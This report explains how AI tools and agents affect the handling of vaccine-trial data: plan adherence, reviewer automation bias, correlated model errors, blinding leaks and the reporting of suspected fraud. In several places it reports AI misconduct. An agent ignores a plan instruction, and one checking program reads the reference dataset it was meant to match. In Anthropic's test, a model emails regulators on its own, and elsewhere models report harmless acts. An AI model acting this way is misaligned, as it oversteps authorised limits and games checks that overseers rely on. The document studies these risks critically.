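The success criterion, the rule for deciding whether the data support the hypothesis, is easy to overlook. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) asked two agents to favour defensible analyses that supported a hypothesis. The estimates hardly changed, but one agent's verdicts did. With the request, 12 of its 20 plans had no rule for reaching a verdict, and in at least ten of those runs it concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. Without the request, nine plans had no rule, and it reached that conclusion in only two of those runs.

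Specifying only the quantity to estimate is not enough either. When Miao and colleagues did this in a further test, agents with opposing beliefs still reached different results because they could vary the rest of the analysis.

Even a complete plan does not guarantee that the program will follow it. When Wu and colleagues gave the agent a detailed plan, seven of the eight finished runs kept the right number of eyes. But the plan also included an instruction, with reasons, to leave the number of injections out of the statistical model. Every run that organized the data as the plan described put that variable in anyway. A similar mistake in a vaccine trial might be adjusting for antibody levels after vaccination. If the vaccine protects people mainly by raising their antibodies, comparing only people with similar levels would hide most of its benefit. When the agent wrote its own plans, two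 of the best plans led to some of the worst programs, so someone has to compare the code with the plan.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that registering an analysis plan offers little protection when a researcher can already run the model on the data as often as they like. The researcher can try many prompts, keep the one that gives the best result, and then register it as the plan. The paper proposes registering the analysis for a model that does not exist yet. A blinded trial has a simpler defence, because nobody can tell which prompt favours the vaccine without the list of who received it. The sponsor can withhold that list from both the agent and the people who instruct it until the plan, prompts, model version and programs are final.

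## Which checks catch the errors?

People are supposed to review most of the AI output described so far, but they don't catch every error. Suppose a model codes 10,000 symptom records in the example trial and gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of those 200 errors will correct 120 and leave 80 in the data.

Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Most experiments on it have tested doctors making diagnoses, so they are only indirect evidence of how a data manager or a laboratory analyst would perform.

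### How doctors respond to wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial from mid-2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's real recommendations, and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians chose to consult the recommendations.

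Physicians with error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors didn't lower scores on the three cases where the advice was sound, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points on average. The trial had no group without AI, so it didn't test whether flawed advice was worse than none.

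An older experiment found a larger effect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammogram ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The review cautions against applying these results directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

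People can also defer to other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as AI advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy with either label. So a second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's answer may be misled by it, as a reviewer of AI output can be.

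Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources. When a physician was right and the assistant was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that none of the sources supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small, and some physicians may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing. Still, if a model quotes a volunteer's diary beside each classification, its mistakes could be harder to reject.

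### When people and AI do better together

Even so, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study improved overall, from 70.8% correct to 82.6%. The assistant was right in 171 cases that they had first got wrong, and they adopted its answer in 110 of these. It was wrong in 48 cases that they had first got right, and they gave up their own answer in 17. An assistant that was wrong in half the cases, as in the Pakistani trial, would have given them far fewer chances to correct their errors and more chances to abandon a right answer.

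A lung pathology trial gives a better idea of what happens when AI errors are rare. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those 120. The AI had led them away from a correct answer in only 12 of the 93. In the other 81, they had also been wrong without it; people and software often struggle with the same difficult cases. The AI seldom misled the pathologists, but they were poor reviewers, catching at most 27 of its 120 errors.

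In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested a workflow meant to keep physicians' judgments separate from the AI's. Seventy US physicians and a customized GPT-4 each assessed a case, and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed. The physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did, compared with 75% for physicians' first answers without AI. But the AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), so there is no sign that adding a physician improved on its accuracy.

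The physicians' and the model's judgments were not fully separate either, because physicians who went first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The transcripts suggested that the model relied on those answers, although it had been instructed to analyse the case independently first. Withholding the other party's answer is more reliable than an instruction to ignore it.

Reviewers also do better if they know which outputs to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial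 doesn't show how much each cue contributed.

A person can also do the work and have AI check it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a tool that alerts clinicians to possible mistakes during a visit. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a serious alert unresolved, whether or not the clinicians had the tool. After the clinic operator improved the tool and actively encouraged its use, the figure fell to 20% among clinicians who had it but stayed at 40% among the others.

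Telling reviewers to be suspicious can backfire, because people sometimes trust AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports on a study in which 227 radiologists were no more accurate on average with help from an AI model that outperformed most of them. The researchers concluded that the radiologists had given its output too little weight.

For the example trial, these results support having an adjudicator review the swab result and symptom diary and record her decision before she sees the model's. This takes about as long as working without AI, so a team might do it only for uncertain cases and a random sample of the rest.

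### How planted errors measure a reviewer

The team in the opening example would see 120 corrections but wouldn't know that another 80 errors remained. It could estimate that number by planting 50 known errors among copies of the records. If the reviewer finds 30 of them, her detection rate is 60%. If she found 120 real errors at that rate, the estimated total is 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200, with 80 still in the data. The estimate is rough because, with only 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 45% to 74%. The number remaining could be from about 40 to 145.

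Airports already do this with baggage screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes systems that project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners are told immediately when they find one, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners recognized some projected images as artificial, and that others showed weapons in places too obvious for a real attacker to choose. If planted errors are easier to find than real ones, the team will overestimate the share of real errors its reviewer catches and underestimate how many remain.

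AI reviewers, too, catch some types of error more often than others. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one system found 53% of planted numerical errors in astrophysics papers but only 9% of planted citation errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. Every system missed the same seven, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. In a vaccine trial, the best protection against omissions is an outside list, such as the list of all 20,000 randomized volunteers. A reviewer who compares it with the analysis dataset can find a missing person without having to notice a gap in the text.

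Reviewers are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a baggage-screening experiment in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. A reviewer who does well on a test in which half the records are wrong may therefore do much worse when only 2% are. Planting errors during routine work makes errors more common, which might itself keep reviewers alert, but the evidence is mixed. The probe-trial experiments found a benefit, while the breast-screening study found that planted targets did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

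Reviewers' expectations affect how much they check. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested an AI reviewer on AI-written briefs, each with nine figures to check against company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment involved only one model and no people, but it is a reason not to quote a supplier's best accuracy figure to reviewers.

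### What a random sample can show

A team can also recheck a random sample of the finished records. If it rechecks 300 and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct records in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. When a sample has no errors, dividing 3 by the number of records checked gives the approximate upper limit. If three of the 300 were wrong, the best estimate would be 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%.

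This assumes that the recheck finds every error in the sample. If the checker sees the model's answer and catches only 60% of errors, a clean sample shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7%.

Even a 1% rate of false cases may be too high, because it can badly distort an efficacy estimate. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need to check about 3,000 records and find no false cases.

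Random samples are also poor at finding missed cases. Suppose the model misses 20 of the example trial's 240 true cases, leaving them among 19,780 people recorded as non-cases. A random sample of 300 of those people would have a 74% chance of containing none of the 20. It would be better to sample heavily from people who had a fever, a cough or a missing swab, and to check every recorded case.

The team should decide in advance what to do if a checked sample contains too many errors. In a European study of psychiatric care (*Study protocol for the development of a European measure of best practice*), staff entered 10% of the data twice. If a centre's error rate exceeded a set limit, its staff had to enter all of their data twice.

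Anyone checking AI output should also define what counts as an error before counting any. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) searched 565 clinical notes written by commercial AI tools and collected 13,678 possible errors. A filter for importance left 5,898, and 618 remained after two AI models tried to refute each one. A supplier and a customer could report very different error rates from the same notes if they defined errors differently.

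Lijo's model of checking gives one way to decide when review is no longer worth the time:

break-even error rate = time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing it).

If checking a draft takes 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10, and missing one adds 600 minutes of work later, checking saves time when more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Showing that a tool's error rate is below that threshold takes 352 error-free drafts in a row. If a missed error creates 6,000 minutes of work, the threshold is 0.083% and the test takes about 3,600 drafts. A missed error about a vaccine's efficacy or potency can also harm people, which strengthens the case for continued review.

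### When two programs make the same mistake

In double programming, two people write separate programs from the same specification, compare the results, and look for the cause of any difference. The method misses an error when both programs give the same wrong answer.

*Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming* surveyed UK clinical trials units. Of the 31 that replied, 24 used independent programming, mostly for a trial's main outcome. Nearly all routinely checked the programs for final analyses, but only 57% did so for interim analyses, which can determine whether a trial stops early.

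If each programmer makes an error 5% of the time, independently of the other, both make one 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the time, so they make the same error at most that often. But if both use the same language model, and the second program repeats 60% of the first one's errors, both give the same wrong answer 5% × 60% = 3% of the time, at least 12 times as often. The last row of the table assumes two different models. The second model is wrong in half the cases where the first is, and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong.

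| How the two programs are written | Same wrong answer | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| By two people working independently | At most 0.25% | About 9.5% |
| With one model | 3% | About 4% |
| With two different models | 1.5% | About 6% |

Using one model also cuts the rate of disagreement from 9.5% to 4%. A manager might see this and think the programs had become more accurate, although each is still wrong 5% of the time.

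Language models do tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. (These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they correspond to the 60% in the table's last row, not to the 60% in the one-model example.)

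Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Using a second model from another company therefore helps less than expected, and the problem may grow as models improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

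When only one system gets the right answer, a vote discards it, but a team that investigates every disagreement can still find it. In Litvak's test, the best single system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The team would also have to check every system's false alarms, which Litvak did not count. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that 83.2% of the flags raised by one AI checker of research papers were real mistakes.

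When a second model checks the first one's work, it shouldn't see the first one's answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model is more likely to adopt a wrong answer if it resembles the errors the model tends to make.

Companies have a strong incentive to automate the second program. *Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that this kind of checking takes 30–50% of all programming effort. Yan and Zhang, both Merck employees, had Claude write checking programs for data from an Alzheimer's trial with 254 participants. Claude first wrote a plan for deriving each variable, which a person reviewed. On average, 97.1% to 100% of values matched the validated datasets, depending on the dataset. The work took about 84 minutes, including 46 minutes of human review,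 compared with an estimated three to five days for a programmer. The trial data are public, so Claude may have been trained on them.

The lowest match rate, 90.9%, was for the variable that assigns each measurement to a visit. Vaccine trials use similar date rules to decide whether an illness counts. In another case, the specification left out a rule, and the checking program filled the gap by reading the reference dataset that its output was supposed to be compared with. An automated code review caught this. Yan and Zhang recommend blocking such access, giving the two copies of the model separate accounts, and keeping them from sharing code or conversations. They warn that the two copies will still tend to misread a specification in the same way, and they regard the human programmer as the only truly independent reviewer.

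One compromise is to have a person write the second program for the main efficacy result without AI, and to use a model for less important tables. That person should also work from the trial protocol, because two programmers who follow the same specification can both reproduce a mistake in it.

### Second assays and manual readings

Laboratories can avoid shared errors by checking a result with a different method. A plaque-counting model may mistake bubbles for plaques, but a test of the virus's genetic material doesn't use the photograph. That test can also detect genetic material from particles that no longer infect cells, so the laboratory has to establish the normal ratio between the two results and investigate when it changes. A disagreement doesn't reveal which method is biased, as the Oxford–AstraZeneca half dose showed.

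Having an analyst count some of the same plates is cheaper and tests the software directly. The analyst should not see the software's count first. Moris and colleagues' comparison of software and manual titres suggests that the difference between the two readings of a well has a standard deviation of about 0.19 log units. A laboratory would then need both readings for about 30 wells to have an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of 0.1 log units, the size in the earlier weak-lot example. Comparing the readings can't reveal a mistake that the analyst and the software share, or one made in diluting the sample.

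In *A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil*, health workers typed in questionnaire answers, and a separate team scanned the paper forms with software that read the marks. The first comparison of the two records found inconsistencies in 2.67% of answers. A typist and a scanner tend to make different mistakes, and the team could settle any disagreement by checking the paper form.

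### Frozen versions, audit trails and a manual fallback

These measurements describe one version of a model. If the team freezes that version, its measured error rate still applies next month, as long as the incoming data stay similar. Known faults also remain until the team tests and approves a replacement. At five minutes a record, rechecking 300 records takes 25 staff hours for each new version, and rechecking 3,000 takes 250. The company also needs an assurance that the supplier won't withdraw the old version during the trial. Even a frozen language model can give different answers to the same request, so the team has to save the output it used.

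An audit trail for AI work records each input and output, the model version, the instructions, and what the reviewer changed. It can reduce the work of correcting an error, though it won't prevent one. If the team discovers that a faulty version coded 600 of 10,000 records, it can recheck those in 50 hours, at five minutes each. Without the trail, it would have to spend 833 hours rechecking all 10,000. Timestamps can also show that a reviewer approved records too quickly to have read them, such as 200 in four minutes, though a slower pace doesn't prove that she read them. The main costs are secure storage for the logs, which may contain medical details, and staff time to examine them.

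A manual fallback lets the work continue if the model fails a check or the supplier withdraws it. The company needs written instructions, staff who can still do the task, and evidence that manual and AI results are comparable. Coding all 10,000 records by hand at five minutes each would take two people, each working 35 hours a week, about 12 weeks. A company that has cut its coding staff to one reviewer would need twice as long, and might be tempted to keep using a model it no longer trusts. Regular manual readings of a sample also help, because they keep analysts in practice.

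## Who should be told what an AI system finds during a trial?

An AI system working on trial data may find things nobody asked it to look for. It may notice that one site's thermometer reads low, that most people with a severe rash got the vaccine, or that two volunteers have identical blood results. The sponsor's study team can deal with the thermometer straight away. But the team must not hear about the rash, because that would reveal who got which injection. And if someone on the team invented the blood results, the alert should not go to that person.

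### How interim results reach the sponsor

During a blinded trial, the sponsor's staff can see how many volunteers have fallen ill, but not how many of them got the vaccine. If the example trial had 60 cases so far, the staff would know the total but not that 50 were controls and 10 were vaccinated. Staff who knew the split might assess the two groups differently or change the analysis to suit the result. Volunteers who heard that the vaccine worked might leave to get it elsewhere.

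The monitoring board still has to look at the split between the vaccine and placebo groups, in case the vaccine is causing harm or works so well that the trial should stop early. *Data and Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Clinical Trials* (Joffe, Babiker and colleagues, 2021), written by members and staff of one such board, describes how that board worked. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) set it up in June 2020 to oversee the COVID-19 vaccine trials that the government funded, including those of Moderna, Janssen and AstraZeneca. Pfizer's trial had a separate board.

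Interim results passed through these steps:

1. The sponsor's team sent the trial data, without group labels, to a separate team of statisticians. These statisticians had a contract with the sponsor but were otherwise independent, and they also received sealed codes showing who got which injection.
2. The statisticians combined the two and prepared tables comparing the groups.
3. In an open session, the company showed the board figures for both groups combined, such as enrolment and missing data. Safety monitors, who were also blinded, described any serious illnesses.
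4. The company left, and in a closed session the statisticians showed the board the results for each group.
5. The statisticians left too, and the board agreed on its recommendations.
6. The board gave its recommendations to an Oversight Group of three people, one each from the company, NIAID and BARDA, a government agency that funded the trials. The board could only advise, so the decision remained with the company and its funders.

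The board's 11 members came from four countries and could receive $200 per meeting. Joffe and colleagues say the members had no financial relationships with companies developing COVID-19 vaccines, but the article's disclosures list fees one member had received from Janssen and research funding another had received from Pfizer until May 2020.

Between meetings, the board also received reports of individual serious illnesses. It was told which injection each person had received so that it could judge whether the vaccine was the cause. In Janssen's trial, one vaccinated volunteer developed a blood clot in a vein that drains the brain, along with a low platelet count. The trial paused, and the board reviewed the case and endorsed the decision to resume, though a single case provided little evidence. There were no more cases in the trial, but others appeared among the public after the vaccine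 was authorised, and US authorities recommended a pause in its use that lasted ten days.

Each trial's plan set the number of cases that would trigger an interim analysis of efficacy. After the first analysis in Moderna's trial, the board recommended showing the results to the company and the government agencies because the vaccine group had far fewer cases. Some other companies had first proposed checking efficacy continuously, starting after only a few cases. Joffe and colleagues considered this statistically valid, but the board recommended one or two planned interim analyses in every trial, so that each trial would need similar evidence to stop early and the public could follow the process.

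### AstraZeneca's interim figures in March 2021

Ordinarily, nobody outside a trial hears from its monitoring board. But in March 2021, the board monitoring AstraZeneca's vaccine trial objected to how the company had presented its results to the public. The dispute shows how a board can correct a company, though it didn't involve AI.

On 22 March, AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19* (2021) reported an efficacy of 79%, based on 141 cases among 32,449 participants. Late that day, the trial's data and safety monitoring board told the company, NIAID and BARDA that the announcement might have included outdated information. NIAID then urged the company to work with the board and release the most up-to-date figures, in a statement carried by Nordic Life Science (*NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*).

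In a blunter letter, the board put efficacy at 69% to 74% on newer data and accused the company of releasing the most favourable figure instead of the most recent and complete one, according to Kahn (2021) in *AstraZeneca’s U.S. trial results debacle further widens its credibility gap*. AstraZeneca replied that it had used a cut-off date of 17 February, set in advance, and that newer results were consistent with those it had announced.

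| Source of the estimate | Cases | Estimated efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca's first announcement | 141 | 79% |
| The board's letter | Not reported | 69–74% |
| AstraZeneca's second announcement, three days after the first | 190 | 76% (95% confidence interval 68–82%) |
| The primary analysis as later published | Not given here | 74.0% (65.3–80.5%) |

The second announcement, AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III Primary Analysis Confirms Safety and Efficacy* (2021), also said that 14 possible or probable cases still needed adjudication, so the estimate might change slightly.

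The trial gave the vaccine to two people for every one who got the placebo. An efficacy of 79% with 141 cases therefore implies about 42 cases in the vaccine group and 99 in the placebo group. By the second announcement, the figures were about 62 and 128. So of the 49 additional cases, about 20 were in the vaccine group and 29 in the placebo group. Those cases alone would give an efficacy of about 65%. With so few cases, the drop could be due to chance.

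The correction from 79% to 76% was small, and Anthony Fauci, who led NIAID, still thought the vaccine was probably very good. The board objected to the company's choice of which figure to publish. Fixing a cut-off date in advance prevents a company from stopping the count at a favourable moment, but it doesn't settle what the company should tell the public once it has newer data. A language model asked to draft a press release from the February tables could make the same kind of mistake. Every number in the draft could match those tables, so a reviewer who compared the two would find nothing wrong.

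### How an AI system can leak interim results

An AI agent can reveal information about who got the vaccine just by answering a question. Suppose a blinded data manager asks an agent why one site has so few cases. The agent can read all the trial's files, including the sealed treatment codes, and it answers that the site happened to give more of its volunteers the vaccine. The answer is correct and useful, but it tells the data manager that volunteers at that site were more likely to have been vaccinated, and it gives a hint that the vaccine works.

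The software that compares trial sites doesn't need the codes, so the simplest protection is not to give it access to them. Telling an agent not to mention the groups is weaker, because it may reveal them by accident or use the codes in its reasoning without saying so. Even without the codes, a model may infer from side effects who was vaccinated, so its reports to blinded staff should not include guesses about groups.

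Results can also leak through logs. If the independent statisticians use a model to prepare the closed tables, a blinded programmer who opens its audit trail to investigate a crash may see "controls 50, vaccine 10". Access to the audit trail has to be as restricted as access to the data it records. That restriction has to cover the software supplier's support staff, who may also be able to read the logs.

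A third risk is sending a summary to the wrong people. A model that drafts both the open and the closed report might attach the wrong one to an email. It might also put a revealing detail in the open report, such as "40 of 10,000 participants had a severe rash". In a trial with 20,000 volunteers, a reader could guess that the figure covers only one group.

The damage from a leak depends on what people do with the information. Suppose staff at a tenth of the example trial's sites learn who was vaccinated, and then swab only half of the vaccinated people with symptoms. The trial would miss about two of its 40 vaccinated cases, and estimated efficacy would rise from 80% to 81%. If this happened at every site, the trial would miss 20 cases and the estimate would be 90%. The smaller rise would be impossible to spot in the results, so staff need to report a leak even if it seems to have made no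 difference.

A sponsor can reduce these risks by using two separate copies of a model. The blinded team's copy has no access to the codes. The independent statisticians run the other copy on their own system, keep its logs, and have a person check the recipients before sending anything out.

If a model helps decide who counts as a case, the statisticians could also use the second copy to compare the model's error rates in the two groups while the trial is still running, which the blinded team can't do. They can report any difference to the board in the closed session. The board could then recommend that people review the records from both groups again, without telling the sponsor which group had more errors.

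### The real-time trials that FDA announced in 2026

On 28 April 2026, FDA announced two early cancer trials that report results to the agency while they are under way: AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE, a phase II trial in mantle cell lymphoma, and Amgen's STREAM-SCLC, a phase Ib trial in small cell lung cancer. Amgen was still choosing its final sites at the time.

In each case, FDA first met the sponsor to set criteria for what to report. The agency then receives signals about safety and endpoints during the trial, instead of waiting for the sponsor to analyse and submit the data. It won't collect all the data on each patient, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026). FDA said it had already received and validated signals from AstraZeneca's trial. Those signals came through Paradigm Health, which calls itself the initiative's sole technology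 provider (Paradigm Health, 2026).

FDA's announcement credits improvements in AI and data science, but it doesn't explain what a model does in either trial. Akin's *FDA Makes Moves To Modernize Drug Development, Clinical Trial Paradigm* (2026) says the planned pilot programme would test whether AI can make early trials more efficient, improve safety monitoring, help choose doses and support earlier decisions about whether to continue. FDA invited comments until 29 May and planned to finish selecting participants in August.

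The main argument for real-time trials is speed. FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said important signals can take years to reach the agency. FDA also hopes to shorten or eliminate the usual gap between testing phases. Its chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, told reporters that the plan could save "months, if not years". Agency leaders also presented it as a way to keep US research competitive with countries like China, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026). Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, quoted in BioSpace's *Amgen, AstraZeneca join FDA effort harnessing cloud for real-time clinical trials* (2026), expected quicker decisions because reporting and analysis are now often done by hand, one step after another.

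Faster reporting could also protect volunteers. Suppose the example vaccine causes a serious reaction in one person in 1,000, and 1,000 people a week receive it. About three people would have reacted by the end of week three, and about ten by the end of week ten. If three reactions were enough to justify a pause, pausing in week three instead of week ten would spare about seven people. But the COVID-19 vaccine board already received reports of serious illnesses between meetings, so a trial with a similar board would gain less from faster reporting.

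The two cancer trials can't show how well this would work for a large vaccine trial. Much of the time in such a trial is spent waiting for enough people to fall ill. Faster reporting doesn't shorten that wait, but it can shorten the data cleaning and analysis that follow. Sponsors expect the benefits to vary, according to Clinical Leader's *The Sponsor Consensus*, which looks at where continuous review could speed up development and where it probably won't help much.

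Early results are also unreliable. If ten of the first 12 cases in the example trial were in the control group and two were in the vaccine group, estimated efficacy would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 96%. Adjudicators might also reject some of those cases. When AstraZeneca made its second announcement in 2021, adjudicators had yet to decide on 14 possible or probable cases.

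Frequent looks also add to the risk of a false success. If each look uses the usual 5% threshold, a useless vaccine would show a significant difference about 14% of the time with five equally spaced looks, and about 25% of the time with 20. Stricter thresholds can correct for this only if the statisticians know about every look that could lead to a decision. Those thresholds don't account for an FDA reviewer who watches the results and informally encourages a sponsor to continue.

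The most important question for a blinded vaccine trial is whether FDA should see results by group. If it does, its staff will know the interim efficacy while they are still advising the sponsor on how to run the trial. One solution would be to send FDA combined figures routinely and let the monitoring board report any serious concern about one group. The COVID-19 vaccine board created a narrow version of this arrangement by amending its charter so that its chair could discuss safety issues with FDA if the company gave permission.

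Industry and academic commenters asked FDA to clarify the pilot's objectives and set up a governance structure with specific metrics, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. Schell, in *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot*, also says questions remain about governance and oversight. Akin's lawyers point out that the gap between phases gives researchers time to see how earlier volunteers are doing, so if the gap shrinks, researchers may need to monitor those volunteers for longer.

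### When a model suspects fabricated data

Sometimes a model finds what looks like fraud. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (May 2025) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4, working as an assistant at an invented drug company, came across evidence that the company planned to falsify a trial's safety data. The model could send emails, and its instructions were to act boldly on its values. It tried to email a list of the evidence to the FDA and the inspector general of the US health department.

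The company and its data were invented, and few sponsors would give an assistant such instructions. The test therefore shows what the model could do, but not how often it would do so in ordinary trial work. Anthropic said earlier models had also behaved this way, though less readily. It warned that such a report could be a mistake if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

Later experiments suggest that an agent's instructions and tools strongly affect how often it contacts outsiders. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) tested agents in various staged cases of misconduct. How often they contacted outsiders varied widely between model families. Agents did so more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when the task was more complex or when they had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. A sponsor can therefore probably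 make unexpected emails to outsiders less likely by giving its agent a clear procedure for raising concerns.

Models can also report harmless acts. When Anthropic tested its auditing tool Petri in 2025, some models tried to report companies for things such as putting sugar in candy. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in all these experiments, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

AI developers have set policies against unauthorized reporting by their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says such reporting could be justified in principle, but tells Claude to rule it out for now because the model's judgment isn't good enough and mistakes could be serious. Claude can still raise concerns, refuse to take part, or use a reporting channel approved by someone with the authority to do so. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly said that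 a model that finds evidence of illegal activity should withhold help but not intervene further without authorization.

### Why most alarms would be wrong

Fabricated data are probably rare, so even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one dataset in 1,000 is fabricated, and a model detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 datasets, 100 are fabricated and the model flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 genuine ones. The share of alarms that are right is

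90 ÷ (90 + 999) = 8.3%.

The model wrongly flags about 11 honest teams for every real fraud it detects. If each dataset came from one trial site, a trial with 150 sites would have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm.

| What happens before anyone acts on an alarm | Fabricated datasets still flagged | Genuine datasets still flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 999 | 8% |
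| A second model checks, and repeats 60% of the false alarms | 81 | 599 | 12% |
| An independent check wrongly confirms only 1% of the false alarms | 81 | 10 | 89% |

The last two rows assume that the second check detects 90% of the real frauds that reach it. A second model that makes similar mistakes hardly helps. Comparing the suspicious data with the original patient records is more likely to work, because it uses evidence the first model didn't have. It might show, for example, that the two identical blood results are one sample that a clerk entered twice.

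The trial's own safeguards could cause some false alarms. If a sponsor plants errors to test its reviewers, an agent that hasn't been told about the test may mistake them for falsified records. Synthetic data used to test software could cause the same mistake.

### Should the alarm go outside the company?

The argument for letting an AI system report outside the company is that the people inside may be responsible for the problem. A manager who told staff to hide serious reactions won't act on an alarm about them. Even an honest company has a financial reason to wait, while volunteers may keep receiving a harmful vaccine. A regulator has no stake in the product, and it can inspect the site and demand records. If a model finds strong evidence of continuing harm and everyone inside ignores it, people could die if no one outside is told.

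But most of the alarms are false, which is a strong reason to check them internally first. If a model screened 10,000 datasets a year and emailed the FDA about each suspicion, it would send about 109 reports, of which 100 would be wrong. Investigators would have less time for the other nine, and a wrongly accused doctor could lose patients or funding before anyone checked the original records.

Even if the suspicion is correct, an email to outsiders could also damage the trial by disclosing medical details or revealing who got the vaccine. Someone who wanted to sabotage a competitor could plant false documents for the model to find. A human employee can ask colleagues for an explanation, give evidence and answer for a false accusation, but a model usually has access only to certain files and can't be held responsible for what it reports.

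For now, it is better for the model to report to named people who can check the evidence, at least one of whom is independent of anyone who may be responsible for the problem. These people can then contact the regulator, and the sponsor should not be able to stop them. This leaves the decision to contact the regulator with people, without relying on a single manager's honesty.

Who is told has to depend on what the model has found and who might be involved. The sponsor should set the reporting routes before the trial begins, because a model cannot reliably determine from the files alone who is implicated.

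| What the model finds | Who hears first | Who should not receive the alarm | If the first recipient is implicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty instrument or missing records | The sponsor's blinded study team | No one, if the report contains no group results | The sponsor's quality staff |
| More harm in one group | The independent statisticians, who alert the board | The study team and trial sites, until the board advises telling them | The board's chair |
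| Signs of fabrication at a site | The sponsor's quality staff | The site's staff, until someone has secured the records | A compliance officer outside the trial team |
| Signs that the sponsor's staff altered data | A compliance officer and an outside contact, both at once | The staff involved and their managers | The outside contact, who can go to the regulator |
| Signs that senior management is involved | The outside contact | Anyone who reports to those managers | The regulator |

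The outside contact could be a lawyer, an ethics committee or a member of the monitoring board. A board member would already know the trial, but investigating fraud is a different job from judging interim results. The board would also have to be allowed to contact the regulator directly. The chair of the COVID-19 vaccine board needed the company's permission to discuss safety with FDA, and that requirement would be a poor safeguard if the company were under suspicion.

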